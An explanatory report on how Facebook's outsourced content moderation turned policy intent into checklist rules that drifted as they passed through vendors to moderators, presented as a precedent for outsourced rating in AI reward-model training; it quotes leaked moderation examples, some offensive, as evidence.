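# Outsourced social media moderation as a precedent for policy drift in AI labelling

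## Background: how Facebook came to outsource its moderation

Content moderation means deciding which posts on a social network stay up, which go behind a warning and which come down. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, writes its moderation rules at its headquarters in Menlo Park, California. Since about 2010 it has paid outside firms to do most of the work of applying them. These firms, of which Accenture and Cognizant became the best known, employ most of Facebook's moderators, who review reported posts.

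Leaked rulebooks, lawsuits and former moderators' accounts make it possible to trace where Facebook's rules changed as they passed from one company to another. AI developers face a similar problem, because they write policies on how their systems should answer people and often hire outside workers to grade the answers by those policies.

### From one page of rules to 15,000 reviewers

In 2007 investigators working for Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, set up Facebook profiles as young teenagers and received sexual advances from adults within days. When the investigators complained, posing as parents, Facebook often responded slowly or not at all. The company, which had about 47 million users, settled. According to Government Technology's *New York, Facebook Come to Terms on Social Network Safety*, it promised to respond within 24 hours to complaints about nudity, pornography,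 harassment or unwelcome contact, and to let an independent examiner report on its compliance for two years.

Some later accounts make the promise sound stricter than it was. *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*, the Irish Times' reprint of a 2021 New York Times investigation, reports that Facebook had to remove flagged pornography within 24 hours. According to CBS News' *Facebook OKs Safeguards To Fight Obscenity*, the company had to "respond and begin addressing" complaints in that time. Either way, the work now had a deadline, and the employees doing it soon could not keep up.

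Dave Willner joined Facebook's team of 12 in-house moderators in about 2009, when the site had some 100 million users. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, he recalls that the team worked from a single page of rules. Willner went on to write a 15,000-word replacement, which became the basis of the Community Standards, Facebook's public content rules. By 2010 the team could not keep up with user reports, and Facebook outsourced the work, which Willner remembers as "strictly a business-ops decision" made without long debate. Former employees told the New York Times that Facebook chose vendors because they were cheaper, brought tax and regulatory benefits, and could add or shed staff quickly in regions where Facebook had no offices and no speakers of the language.

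Accenture, which already did accounting for Facebook, also had a moderation contract by 2012, mainly for work outside the United States. Facebook sent employees to Manila and Warsaw to train the first few dozen moderators. Accenture supplied about 300 workers in 2015 and about 3,000 in 2016. By 2021, according to The Irish Times, it employed more than a third of Facebook's reviewers, under contracts worth at least $500 million a year that also covered other services. From 2012 on, Facebook hired at least ten consulting and staffing firms for moderation, including Cognizant, which stopped doing this work after 2019.

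Facebook had about 1,000 moderators in 2013, most of them already outsourced, and 4,500 in 2016. It expanded again after a series of violent videos. In 2017 moderators took more than two hours to remove footage of a fatal shooting in Cleveland, and about a day to remove a video in which a man in Thailand killed his baby daughter. On May 3, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company would add 3,000 reviewers to its existing 4,500, according to Fortune's *Facebook Will Add 3,000 Workers to Monitor Live Video* (2017). When Facebook's executives announced such numbers, they generally did not mention that most of the new reviewers would work for other companies. By December 2018 the company had about 15,000 moderators at more than 20 sites, working in over 50 languages, according to Facebook (2018).

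Justin Osofsky, who ran Facebook's global operations, defended outsourcing moderation in a message to staff, *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (Osofsky, 2019). He wrote that established partners had helped Facebook add locations and languages quickly and could move people between problems as needs changed. He did not discuss cost. In *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) compared the $28,800 a year earned by a moderator at Cognizant's site in Phoenix, Arizona, with the median of $240,000 in salary, bonuses and stock for Facebook's own employees.

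### The chain

Facebook's rules started with its policy team, which by 2020 had more than 100 people under Monika Bickert, a former federal prosecutor. The team considered trends that reviewers had noticed, complaints from outside, and advice from academics and advocacy groups. Every two weeks it brought proposed changes to a meeting of staff from around the company. Reporters for Vice's *The Impossible Job* sat in on one in June 2018, which teams from 11 offices joined in person or by video. The team issued the Community Standards and more detailed internal guidelines, with slide decks and spreadsheets, that spelled the rules out as yes-or-no tests.

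Facebook's operations staff connected the policy team with the vendors. They negotiated the contracts, held weekly calls and quarterly reviews with each vendor, visited the sites, and passed on policy updates and training material. Facebook's software sorted reported posts into queues by language or type of violation. Arun Chandra, the executive in charge of the vendors, told Barrett, "We don't drive the day-to-day activities of the reviewers."

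Vendor managers received the contract, the performance targets and the updates, and turned them into hiring, shifts, training and daily instructions. What moderators were taught and told to do depended a good deal on these managers. Silver (2018), Facebook's vice president of operations, promised in *Hard Questions* that every reviewer would get at least 80 hours with a live instructor. Trainees at Phoenix had about four weeks of training. Christopher Gray, who moderated in Dublin for an Irish vendor called CPL Resources, remembered eight days of slides, or 64 hours at eight hours a day.

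Moderators worked alongside subject matter experts, who knew the policies better and came over when a moderator raised a hand, and quality auditors (QAs), who rechecked a sample of moderators' decisions. In Phoenix, both were paid a dollar an hour more than moderators. One Phoenix moderator made roughly 1,500 decisions a week, of which auditors rechecked 50 or 60. Facebook's own employees then rechecked some of the auditors' decisions. A moderator's accuracy score was the share of sampled decisions the auditors agreed with, and a low score could get a moderator fired.

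At the end of the chain, moderators worked through a queue of posts one at a time. In Dublin they could choose "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing", which put a warning over the post. A moderator who deleted a post also had to pick the rule it broke. The chain was also meant to carry difficult cases back up, so a moderator could escalate an unclear one to someone with the authority to settle it. The hardest and most urgent cases reached a headquarters team named Risk and Response, and the policy team might then write a new rule or change an old one.

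Pay varied by country. Moderators started at $15 an hour in Phoenix in 2019 and at €12.98 (about $14) in Dublin in 2017. In Hyderabad, India, some started at 250,000 rupees a year, or about $3,300, according to a 2019 Reuters report that Barrett cites. He also notes that Facebook promised a minimum of $18 to $22 an hour in American cities by mid-2020.

The figures for workload look contradictory until they are set beside the place and the date.

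| Site and vendor | When | Items per shift | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin, CPL; posts from former Soviet republics, in Facebook's own building | about 2016–17 | 60 to 80 | Barrett |
| Dublin, CPL; same moderator, after a move to CPL's building | about 2017–18 | 350 | Barrett |
| Dublin, CPL; another moderator, who began on pornography | from 2017 | 600 to 800, and 1,000 in a backlog | Barrett |
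| Phoenix, Cognizant | early 2019 | up to 400 | Newton |
| Austin, Accenture | until April 2021 | 500 to 700 | The Irish Times |

Moderators quoted in The New York Times' *Inside Facebook's Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech*, first published in December 2018, gave a higher figure of about 1,000 items a day at eight to ten seconds each. They did not name their site. Much of the variation between figures probably reflects the queue, since a nude photograph takes seconds to judge and a veiled threat in Russian takes longer. Some figures are also targets, while others are moderators' recollections. Barrett reports that users or software flagged three million items a day in 2020. Shared among 15,000 moderators working five days in seven, that is about 280 each per working day, so shifts of 1,000 were probably typical only of fast queues and backlogs.

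Facebook denied that this amounted to a quota. Silver wrote that reviewers did not have to evaluate a set number of posts and should take the time they needed. The moderators' accounts do not directly contradict her, because the firms Facebook hired could set the pace without Facebook imposing a quota. Phoenix had no formal quota, but managers there asked one moderator to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s. In Dublin, CPL's team leaders set a daily "game plan".

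### Policy drift and AI labelling

In this report, policy drift is the gap that opens between policy intent and actual decisions as a policy passes from its writers to the people who apply it. Policy intent is what the writers meant to achieve, including in cases the text does not cover. In 2016, for example, Facebook removed the 1972 photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing an explosion in Vietnam. Its rules on nudity and child exploitation could justify the removal, but this was not what the company wanted once it had considered the case. After a public outcry, it restored the picture and made an exception for newsworthy content. Political scientists use the term differently. Jacob Hacker, for instance, uses "drift" for cases where a rule stays the same but changing circumstances alter its effect, as when prices rise and the legal minimum wage does not.

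AI behaviour labelling has a similar division of labour. A developer writes guidelines that describe a good answer, including, for example, when the system should refuse or how it should handle a medical question. Raters, many of them employed by vendors, read a prompt with two or more answers and mark which best fits the guidelines, or grade each one. The developer uses thousands of these judgements to train a reward model, which gives a numerical score to an answer to a given prompt. In the usual version, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead for A means about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the AI system to produce answers that score highly. A moderator's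 mistake affects one post and any copies of it, but a mistake that raters make consistently can enter the reward model and affect answers that no rater sees.

### What the evidence can bear

Leaked files are the strongest evidence of what Facebook's moderation rules said. ProPublica and the Guardian published material from them in 2017, and Vice did so in 2018. Later that year, an employee gave the New York Times more than 1,400 pages, which Facebook confirmed were authentic, though it said it had updated some since. The files don't show how moderators applied the rules, and the evidence for that comes mostly from interviews. Newton spoke to a dozen current and former Cognizant employees in Phoenix, all of whom had signed non-disclosure agreements, and gave them pseudonyms. The investigation reprinted in The Irish Times drew on more than 40 people, most of them anonymous for the same reason.

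Some of the claims were made by named people in court cases. Most of these cases are about psychological harm, including the class action by American moderators that Facebook settled for $52 million in 2020 without admitting wrongdoing, so they provide less evidence of whether anyone applied the rules as their writers meant. The fourth source is the companies. Facebook told Newton that the stories he had heard did not reflect the daily experience of most contractors, and invited him to Phoenix, where five volunteers told him, with their boss sitting beside them, that they felt safe and supported.

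Both Facebook and its former moderators had reasons to slant their accounts. Many of the moderators left unhappy, some after being dismissed over their accuracy scores, and several were suing or considering it when they spoke. Most of the testimony comes from four of the more than 20 sites (Phoenix, Tampa, Austin and Dublin), and nearly all of it dates from 2017 to 2021. The large operations in Manila and Hyderabad hardly appear. Reports of a practice deserve a good deal of trust if moderators at several sites describe it independently, or if a leaked file or a Facebook executive confirms it. A single person's story is evidence that something happened at one site, but doesn't show how common it was. Facebook could have reduced the uncertainty, but it turned down Barrett's repeated requests to visit a site and would not tell him what share of its moderators worked for vendors or how many of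 them left each year.

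## How policies became yes-or-no rules

When Dave Willner joined Facebook's content team, its rules fit on a single page, which ended with an instruction to take down anything else that made him uncomfortable. Charlotte Willner, his future wife, had been doing customer service and moderation there for a year, and remembered being trained in much the same way, to take down a post if it made her feel bad in her gut. This worked for a few moderators in California who had a lot in common with the American college students whose posts they judged. It stopped working as Facebook spread to countries its employees knew little about and hired moderators there.

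In early drafts of a replacement, Willner's team told moderators to remove things that were mean, racist or bullying. He dropped those words because forty moderators told to delete racist speech would not agree on what was racist. Willner told Vice that Facebook also tested letting moderators use their own judgement. Two moderators reviewed the same posts independently and often disagreed. Willner decided that the rules had to be based on features anyone could see. His example was that you can't tell people to delete photos of ugly clothes, but you can tell them to delete photos of orange hats.

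Art gave him particular trouble, since nothing visible in a picture makes it art. But he noticed that moderators had to recognise art only when a picture broke another rule, such as the nudity rule, so he could treat art as an exception to that rule.

Jud Hoffman, Willner's boss, did something similar for threats. A moderator in another country can't know whether someone might carry out a threat, so Hoffman's team looked for four details: a time, a place, a method and a target. If a post gave three of them, moderators removed it. Facebook's guidelines still depended on specific detail in 2017, when The Guardian's *Facebook's secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence* published some of them. Moderators could leave up a sentence explaining how to break a woman's neck, which has a method but no time, place or particular victim. They had to delete "Someone shoot Trump", which has only a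 method and a target, because Facebook gave heads of state special protection.

Bullying usually involves a history between two people and a difference in power, and moderators could see neither. Facebook generally settled on removing a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and that they didn't like it. Hoffman later said he was sure people had gamed this rule, and that he still didn't know whether it had been the right decision.

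YouTube's rules developed in a similar way. Its reviewers had a one-page bulleted list in mid-2006 and a six-page booklet by that autumn. By 2011, with outsourced moderators and far more video, YouTube had a long set of precise rules with exceptions. Facebook and YouTube had different products and staff but arrived at the same kind of rulebook, which suggests that volume and a dispersed workforce mattered more than anything peculiar to Facebook.

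### Rules and standards

Lawyers would say Willner replaced standards with rules. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, and a limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. An officer enforcing the standard has to consider the weather, the traffic and the road, while one enforcing the rule only has to check the driver's speed.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. The drafters of a rule decide it in advance, while a standard leaves it to whoever judges the case afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to apply and obey, so they are worth writing when the same question comes up very often. This was the case at Facebook, whose moderators were reviewing more than 10 million posts a week in 2018, according to Vice. If a yes-or-no test saved 20 seconds on each post, it would save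 about 55,000 hours a week, or the work of nearly 1,400 full-time employees.

Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from how detailed a law should be. Rules can be simple, like a speed limit, or complicated, like most of a tax code. Facebook's rules became more complicated, closer to those in a tax code.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the philosopher Frederick Schauer studied what happens when a rule's results conflict with its purpose. He used the example of a restaurant that bans dogs because one annoyed the customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out quiet dogs that would annoy nobody, and under-inclusive because it lets in other things that annoy people just as much. "Dog" is a proxy for "nuisance" that is easier to check and usually gives the same answer. Schauer argued that some of these bad results are unavoidable. A doorman who admits any dog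 that seems well behaved has stopped applying the rule and gone back to judging nuisances himself.

According to The New York Times, Facebook wanted moderators to follow its rules blindly so that they would be consistent and unbiased. Policy drift could therefore begin at headquarters. A moderator could apply a rule perfectly and still produce a result the company didn't want, because the company had already replaced its purpose with a proxy when it wrote the rule.

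### What the leaks contained

The Guardian's reporters saw more than 100 training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts that Facebook had given moderators within the previous year. The documents covered violence, hate speech, terrorism, pornography, self-harm, match-fixing and cannibalism. Much of the guidance matched a type of post with an action. For example, Facebook told moderators to mark videos of violent deaths as disturbing and hide them from minors, but adults could still see them because they might learn something about mental illness or war crimes. It allowed photographs of non-sexual child abuse unless the poster was celebrating the abuse, partly so that someone might identify and rescue the child.

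In June 2017, ProPublica published *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017), a report based on documents that Facebook used to train moderators on hate speech and political expression. Angwin and Grassegger explained the reasoning behind decisions that had looked arbitrary to outsiders, and interviewed Willner and Hoffman about where the rules came from.

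The New York Times's files, more than 1,400 pages, consisted of dozens of disorganised PowerPoint presentations and Excel spreadsheets with no master file. The guidelines on hate speech ran to about 200 pages. Moderators had to sort posts into three tiers of severity and remember six "designated dehumanizing comparisons". Other files listed words and emojis that might show support for a banned group, or gave instructions for one country, such as a 40-page guide to Pakistan's 2018 election. Facebook said the files were only for training, but moderators said they consulted them every day. If so, moderators would often have decided real posts using slides meant to illustrate a policy.

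The latest of the four leaks concerns the rules on "hateful conduct" that Meta announced on 7 January 2025. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) and Platformer's *Inside Meta's dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* published training material in which Meta explained the changes mostly through invented posts. In The Intercept's document, Meta marked each post "Allow" or "Remove". In Platformer's, Meta answered questions, such as whether moderators should remove insults about mental illness aimed at people's gender or sexual orientation ("no"), and listed permitted posts. A Meta spokesman implicitly confirmed that The Intercept's document was genuine by telling the site that one example in it was a mistake.

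### Two protected traits

On one slide that Angwin and Grassegger obtained, Facebook asked moderators which of three groups (female drivers, Black children or white men) it protected from hate speech, and the correct answer was white men.

A moderator needed two short lists to reach that answer. In 2017, the first list contained the attacks that counted: calls for exclusion, violence or segregation; degrading generalisations; dismissal; cursing; and slurs. The second contained the protected traits: race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. Facebook protected a group only if every trait that defined it was on the second list.

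Facebook protected a group only if every trait that defined it was on the list. White men were protected because race and sex were both listed. Black children and female drivers were not protected, because age and driving weren't listed. Adding a trait to a group's description could therefore remove protection but never create it, so Facebook protected Black people as a whole but not Black children.

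Facebook had sensible reasons for the rule. Its default was to allow speech, and groups such as female drivers hadn't seemed especially sensitive, according to someone familiar with the decision. Protecting every group with at least one listed trait would have covered Russian soldiers and Catholic politicians, and classed much ordinary political criticism as hate speech.

The rule was meant to stop attacks on people for what they are while leaving room to criticise them for what they do or believe. Moderators tested for this by checking whether every trait that defined the target was on the protected list. The test fails when the extra trait is harmless, such as being a child, or when a writer adds an adjective to an attack on a whole group. After a terrorist attack in London, Clay Higgins, a Louisiana congressman, wrote on Facebook that all "radicalized" Muslims should be killed, and moderators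 left the post up because the adjective made his target a subset of Muslims. They removed a post by Didi Delgado, a Black Lives Matter activist, that called all white people racist, and Facebook disabled her account for seven days.

Critics of the slide combined two complaints. Danielle Citron, a law professor, objected that a colour-blind rule would "protect the people who least need it". She was criticising what Facebook intended, since the company openly meant to protect all races and both sexes equally. The other complaint was that Black children weren't protected. Facebook seems not to have wanted this result, because it added age to the list after the article appeared but kept white men protected.

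Adding age didn't change how Facebook's rules combined categories. ProPublica reported in *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, published later in 2017, that moderators would still accept attacks on poor children, beautiful women or Indian taxi drivers. By August 2018 Facebook had also reversed its position on women drivers, telling Vice that it now removed attacks on them. Each change dealt with a group that someone had pointed out.

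A moderator at Cognizant's Phoenix site described another gap to Newton. He had to leave up "Autistic people should be sterilized", because autism wasn't a protected characteristic, but would have had to remove "Men should be sterilized". The rule was meant to stop attacks on people for what they are, but moderators applied it by checking a list of characteristics. This was a clear case of the list failing that purpose, since governments in several countries forcibly sterilised disabled people in the twentieth century and nobody has done this to men in general. The moderator's account may reflect how Phoenix read the list more than what Facebook wrote, because the 2017 version included serious disability. By 2025, Meta's own examples for moderators included a post asking whether all autistic women were ugly, which it told them to remove.

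### Phrases and names

Facebook often dealt with awkward results by adding an exception, which usually depended on a phrase. "I hate all men" had always broken the rules. In January 2019, Newton reports, Facebook told moderators to consider whether the writer had just been through a break-up, so that "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all men" could stay. The original rule was meant to remove hatred of a sex, but its proxy, a statement of hatred that named one, also caught people venting after a bad week. Adding the mention of a recent break-up made the proxy slightly better. The exception still doesn't help a woman who writes that she hates all men because her father beat her, though she has at least as good an excuse, and a man who does hate women could use it to keep his post up by mentioning a break-up with a girlfriend.

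In June 2018 Facebook told moderators to allow praise of the Taliban, which it normally forbade, if the post mentioned the group's decision to enter a cease-fire. Meta's 2025 rules banned claims that one race or religion is less intelligent than another, but only if they came "without support". In one permitted example, the writer began by saying they had just read a statistical study. Meta presumably wanted to leave room for discussion of research. As The Intercept points out, it isn't clear whether the writer would have to link to the study or could just claim that one existed.

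To police dangerous organisations, Facebook kept a spreadsheet of every group and person it had barred as a hate figure, and told moderators to remove any post that praised, supported or represented one of them. Sana Jaffrey, who studies Indonesian politics, told The New York Times that the bans were a kind of shortcut. Moderators can look for a name or a logo much more easily than they can judge when a political opinion becomes dangerous.

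Facebook wanted to stop violent and hateful movements from using the platform to gain support, but its moderators went by a list of banned groups. When a banned group in Indonesia co-sponsored a collection for victims of a volcano, Facebook told moderators to remove the appeals, even though the donations would have helped people who had lost their homes. In Sri Lanka, it removed posts mourning members of the Tamil minority who had died in the civil war, because it banned any positive mention of the Tamil rebels. Users could still praise government forces, which had also committed atrocities. The list was also uneven across countries. Facebook had banned dozens of far-right groups in Germany, where the authorities watched the company closely, but only one in Austria.

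The leaks contain many smaller substitutions of the same kind. Facebook didn't always explain its reasons, so some of the purposes in this table are inferred from the rules.

| Subject | Likely purpose | What moderators checked | Where the two part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual art, 2017 | Keep art and remove pornography | Whether someone made the picture by hand | Moderators remove a digital painting of a couple having sex and keep a crude pencil sketch of the same scene | The Guardian |
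| Public figures, 2017 | Let people criticise the powerful harshly | Whether the person had over 100,000 followers on a social network | A teenager with one popular video loses some protection from abuse | The Guardian |
| Migrants, 2017 | Allow hostility to immigration but not dehumanising language | Whether the insult was an adjective or a noun | "Filthy" stays up and "filth" comes down | Angwin and Grassegger |
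| White nationalism, 2018 | Ban racial supremacy without banning every separatist movement | Whether the post explicitly excluded other races | A call for an all-white state stays up | Vice |
| Disgust, 2025 | Remove claims that a group makes people ill | Whether the group was the cause of the sickness | "Migrants are no better than vomit" stays up; "Muslims make me want to throw up" comes down | The Intercept |

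### The 2025 rules

Many of the examples Meta wrote in 2025 shocked people for a different reason. The company had changed what it wanted to allow. Joel Kaplan, its new head of global policy, said it was getting rid of restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender, and that its systems had become too complicated to enforce. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied how platforms moderate speech, told The Intercept that the changes pandered to one political party. If she is right, the fault lies in the policy's intent, and a moderator who allows "I'm a proud racist" is carrying out that intent.

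In May 2018, Facebook's training slides included an illustration that described being transgender or genderfluid as a mental disorder. Moderators had to leave it up because it showed no actual person. That test had failed as a proxy, and Facebook soon closed the gap by telling moderators to remove the picture as a statement of inferiority. In 2025, by contrast, Meta changed the rule's purpose by allowing people to call transgender people mentally ill, on the grounds that people do so in political and religious debate.

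But the 2025 material has the same kind of gaps as the earlier rules. In one document, Meta still banned comparisons to subhuman things but permitted users to call immigrants filthy pieces of excrement. It had downgraded comparisons with filth to "insults", so the more general ban no longer covered them. Platformer contrasted a permitted example calling a trans person "an it" with the policy's statement that Meta removes dehumanising speech. Meta allowed users to say that all immigrants are thieves and all Japanese people are gangsters, but not that all Black people are drug dealers. The Intercept reports no reason for the distinction.

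The example Meta disowned was a slur beneath a photograph of a 17-year-old girl. Its spokesman said the company had meant it as an example of what moderators should remove. But he did not withdraw another permitted example, which used the same slur beneath a photograph of high school students. Moderators reading the document could hardly have told which one was the error.

Meta had also removed some of the text that could have helped them. Schneider (2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*) found that the company had deleted its statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion", along with every mention that it might lead to offline violence. A moderator who knows why a rule exists can at least see when a case falls outside its purpose and escalate it. Platformer quotes one surviving explanation, that people speak more freely when they don't feel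 attacked for who they are, but this gives moderators little help in deciding between vomit and nausea.

### Facebook's defence

Facebook's executives knew that their rules gave odd results but defended them, mainly on the grounds of consistency. Willner told Vice that if Facebook couldn't ensure consistency, then "Facebook functionally has no policy." Two people who post the same sentence should get the same decision, whichever moderator reviews it.

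Monika Bickert, the head of the policy team, added that detailed criteria protect users from moderators' own prejudices. Reviewers in California and Dublin may have different ideas of what is hateful, so Facebook gave them criteria to check instead of asking for their opinions, and they removed a post if it met the criteria. She also wanted the same rules everywhere, because friends in different countries talk to each other on Facebook. This is why she wouldn't judge the white nationalism rule by white nationalists alone. Her team asked whether it would want the same rule for every group that spoke that way, and the company mentioned Basque, Zionist and Black separatist movements.

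Willner said that because Facebook made millions of decisions a day, it had to be more utilitarian than a court, and that its approach was "fundamentally not rights-oriented". He and his colleagues tried to get as many decisions right as they could, and accepted some decisions that a judge with a week for each case would never have made.

Facebook also had a technical reason to use yes-or-no rules. Guy Rosen, a vice president of product management, told Vice that moderators' choices provided the data for Facebook's software. If people had already recorded that an image contained certain features, the company could write a program to remove it automatically, or train one to find others like it. A moderator's verdict that a post was "hateful" would have been much less useful for this.

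Bickert told The New York Times that there was "a real tension" between having enough nuance for every situation and having policies that Facebook could enforce accurately and explain cleanly. Rosen said that another exception might make the policy fit more cases but also lead moderators to make more mistakes. As an invented example, suppose that a simple rule gives a bad result in 8 posts out of 100 even when moderators apply it correctly, and that they misapply it in 2 others. If an exception cuts the 8 to 5 but raises the 2 to 6, Facebook makes 11 bad decisions instead of 10, so a policy team can be right to leave a known flaw in place.

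### Where the rules worked

The volume of posts is a convincing defence of yes-or-no rules. Nobody has proposed a way to have 10 million posts a week reviewed by people with the time and knowledge to consider each on its merits, and Kaplow's reasoning favours rules in this situation.

The evidence on consistency is weaker. Willner gave no figures for his test, and ProPublica found that moderators with detailed rules could still disagree about simple cases. They removed a comment that said "Death to the Muslims" but left up a picture with a caption saying that the only good Muslim was a dead one. ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 decisions that its readers had complained about. Facebook admitted mistakes in 22, defended 19, said its moderators had never ruled on 6, and had too little information about the other 2. Because these were all decisions that readers thought were wrong, the figures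 can't be used to estimate how often moderators erred overall.

The 19 decisions that Facebook defended show more about the rules. In one, moderators left up a photograph of a Black man with a fried chicken bucket on his head, above a caption in mock dialect about food stamps and watermelon. Facebook said that it contained no specific attack on a protected group. Moderators removed a reader's exasperated complaint about racial inequality, which said that white people were "the fucking most". A spokesperson conceded that the guidelines were sometimes blunter than Facebook would like, because it wanted to apply them in every region and culture.

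How well a test works depends a good deal on its subject. In 2018 Facebook said that its software, rather than its users, had detected 96 per cent of the nudity and sexual activity it removed, but only 38 per cent of the hate speech. Software does well when what matters is visible in the post, so the difference shows how far a visible feature can stand in for the wrong a rule targets, though only roughly, because Facebook also had too little data to train its hate speech software in most languages. Nudity rules also fail, as they did over the photograph from Vietnam, but the exceptions are fairly few and Facebook could describe some of them. The Guardian reports that the "terror of war" exception Facebook wrote after that episode didn't cover naked children in photographs of the Holocaust.

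Hate speech is harder to capture in a yes-or-no rule because the harm often lies in what readers understand, and changing a word can remove the forbidden feature without changing the meaning. Even people with more time than moderators disagree about what a post means. The Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta set up to review its decisions, overturned the company in two cases about posts on immigration, one of them German, but a minority of its members dissented. They did not think the German post said or implied that all or most immigrants were gang rapists, which is the kind of question Facebook expected a moderator to settle in seconds.

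Bickert's argument about bias holds only partly for individual moderators. Moderators told Vice that they still had to judge whether a photograph showed what Facebook meant by cleavage, or whether a post was sarcastic. Rules also spread their writers' assumptions to every site at once. A moderator who followed the list of banned groups perfectly would still have treated the German and Austrian far right differently. Executives could also set a rule aside. Donald Trump's 2015 call to keep Muslims out of the United States broke Facebook's written ban on calls for exclusion, according to Angwin and Grassegger, but Mark Zuckerberg decided to leave it up.

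Another advantage of rules, in Kaplow's account, is that people can find out in advance what they may do. For most of the period, Facebook's users couldn't. Segarra (2017), in *We Get Things Wrong*, reports Bickert's explanation that Facebook kept some of its methods private to stop people from finding "workarounds". Workarounds are a real danger when a rule depends on one phrase, but much less so when moderators must judge whether a post is hateful. In April 2018 Facebook published much of its internal guidance, which it has cited in answer to the charge of secrecy. But it left out many of the words, symbols and images that decided a case, and in 2025 Meta was still giving moderators examples that users couldn't see.

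Facebook could have relied more on its moderators. MySpace, its main rival in the late 2000s, banned Holocaust denial in 2009 and gave its moderators wide freedom to decide what counted. Brian Fishman, who worked on counterterrorism for Facebook, told The New York Times that the company should consider leaving more decisions to moderators, since they might understand local politics better. That would have required moderators who knew the region and had time to think. According to the newspaper, Facebook's files on the Balkans seemed to have been written for English speakers using Google Translate, which had turned the name of the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić into "Rodney Young". Moderators who couldn't read a post could judge little for themselves, so a list of names was probably better than nothing.

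## How rule changes reached the moderators

Moderators in Phoenix learned Facebook's current rules in training, but Facebook then formally revised them every two weeks and issued smaller instructions almost every day. Each change had to pass from the policy team to the operations staff, then to the vendor, and then to the moderators. Some changes arrived days late, some contradicted instructions that were still on display, and at least one disappeared for three years.

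### From the meeting to the screen

The policy team met every other Tuesday morning to discuss proposed changes, according to The New York Times. Newton reports that official changes typically reached moderators every other Wednesday. The changes came as slide decks of 10 to 20 pages, according to *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death*, a 2019 BuzzFeed News investigation that drew on interviews with moderators and hundreds of pages of leaked documents. At that rate, a moderator would have had to absorb 260 to 520 pages of changes a year.

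According to Meta's *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Öcalan, founder of the PKK*, an August 2021 reply to the Oversight Board, operations staff wrote detailed guidelines into the moderators' review software. Trainers then prepared a short video for a minor change or an instructor-led class for a larger one, and moderators took the training in the two weeks before the new rule came into force. The moderators who spoke to BuzzFeed News in 2019 remembered updates that arrived too late, or that Facebook later changed or withdrew. Facebook may have improved its methods between 2019 and 2021, or it may have told the Board how the process was supposed to work rather than how it worked in practice.

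Two weeks of training would have been too slow for breaking news, so managers posted instructions about it almost daily on Workplace, a version of Facebook that the company sells to employers and also used internally.

Rule changes reached moderators through the vendor. At Cognizant, a policy team of six or seven people explained Facebook's rules to the moderators, and in Phoenix one middle manager did most of the interpreting. Moderators couldn't ask Facebook questions directly, so team leaders entered them in a spreadsheet, where many went unanswered. Sometimes an answer reached only the person who had asked, so someone else had to ask again. Over Christmas 2018, replies slowed so much that many moderators assumed Facebook's staff had gone on holiday. A former moderator told BuzzFeed News that most people doing the job couldn't tell whether a clarification came from Facebook or from somebody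 at Cognizant. The difference mattered because the vendor sometimes filled gaps in the rules itself.

### Where a moderator had to look

Newton describes several places where a moderator might look for the current rule. The public Community Standards and the longer internal guidelines had the most authority. Even these could differ, because Facebook needed four to six weeks to translate an update to the public text into every language it covered, according to Meta (2021). A user reading an outdated translation could be following a rule that moderators had already stopped applying.

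Known Questions was a companion document to the internal guidelines, with about 15,000 words of commentary on difficult points. It was as long as the rulebook Dave Willner had written at the start of the decade. Moderators had to cross-reference it every day until 2018, when Facebook merged it into the internal guidelines to make it easier to search.

Moderators also asked each other. During a mass shooting, for example, they tried to agree whether a graphic image should come down or go behind a warning. Sometimes they settled on the wrong answer, and managers had to walk the floor explaining the right one.

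Workplace probably caused the most trouble. Like Facebook, it ranked posts by engagement, roughly how much people reacted to and commented on them, so the newest instruction didn't necessarily appear first. An instruction that had been up for several hours would usually have attracted more comments than a correction posted a minute ago, so the ranking tended to favour the outdated one. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed.

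After a gunman killed dozens of people at a music festival in Las Vegas in October 2017, managers told moderators to remove a video. A few hours later, in a separate post, the managers told them to leave it up. Moderators acted on whichever post Workplace showed them. Diana, a former moderator, told Newton that conflicting instructions like these came all the time and lowered her team's scores.

The reversal may have been sensible, since managers often learn more about a video in the hours after an attack. But both instructions stayed in the feed, and a moderator with seconds for each post would have had to find both and compare the times. If managers had edited a single page for each event, moderators would have seen only the current instruction. A history of the earlier versions would still have helped the auditors, who needed to know which instruction was in force when a moderator made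 a decision.

Official slide decks on special subjects also contained errors. Moderators told Newton that Facebook had sent them material that referred to members of the House of Representatives as senators, gave the wrong date for an election, and misnamed the high school in Parkland, Florida, where a gunman killed 17 people in 2018. These mistakes probably led to few wrong decisions, but they suggest that nobody checked the decks very carefully.

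### The deck of December 2018

BuzzFeed News reviewed 18 of the regular policy updates from 2018 and 2019 and described the first six slides of one from December 2018. The last column of this table shows what each change would have meant for a moderator.

| Slide | What Facebook changed | What a moderator then had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vomiting emoji, which Facebook had classed as possible hate speech earlier that year, could now also count as bullying | Work out whom the emoji was aimed at, and choose between two rules when deleting the post |
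| 2 | New instructions for images of dead suicide bombers | Learn a separate rule for one kind of picture of a dead person |
| 3 | Images of a cannibal without the victim became acceptable | Check for a victim before deleting |
| 4 | Clearer rules on adults who solicit children | Compare the new wording with what they had been doing |
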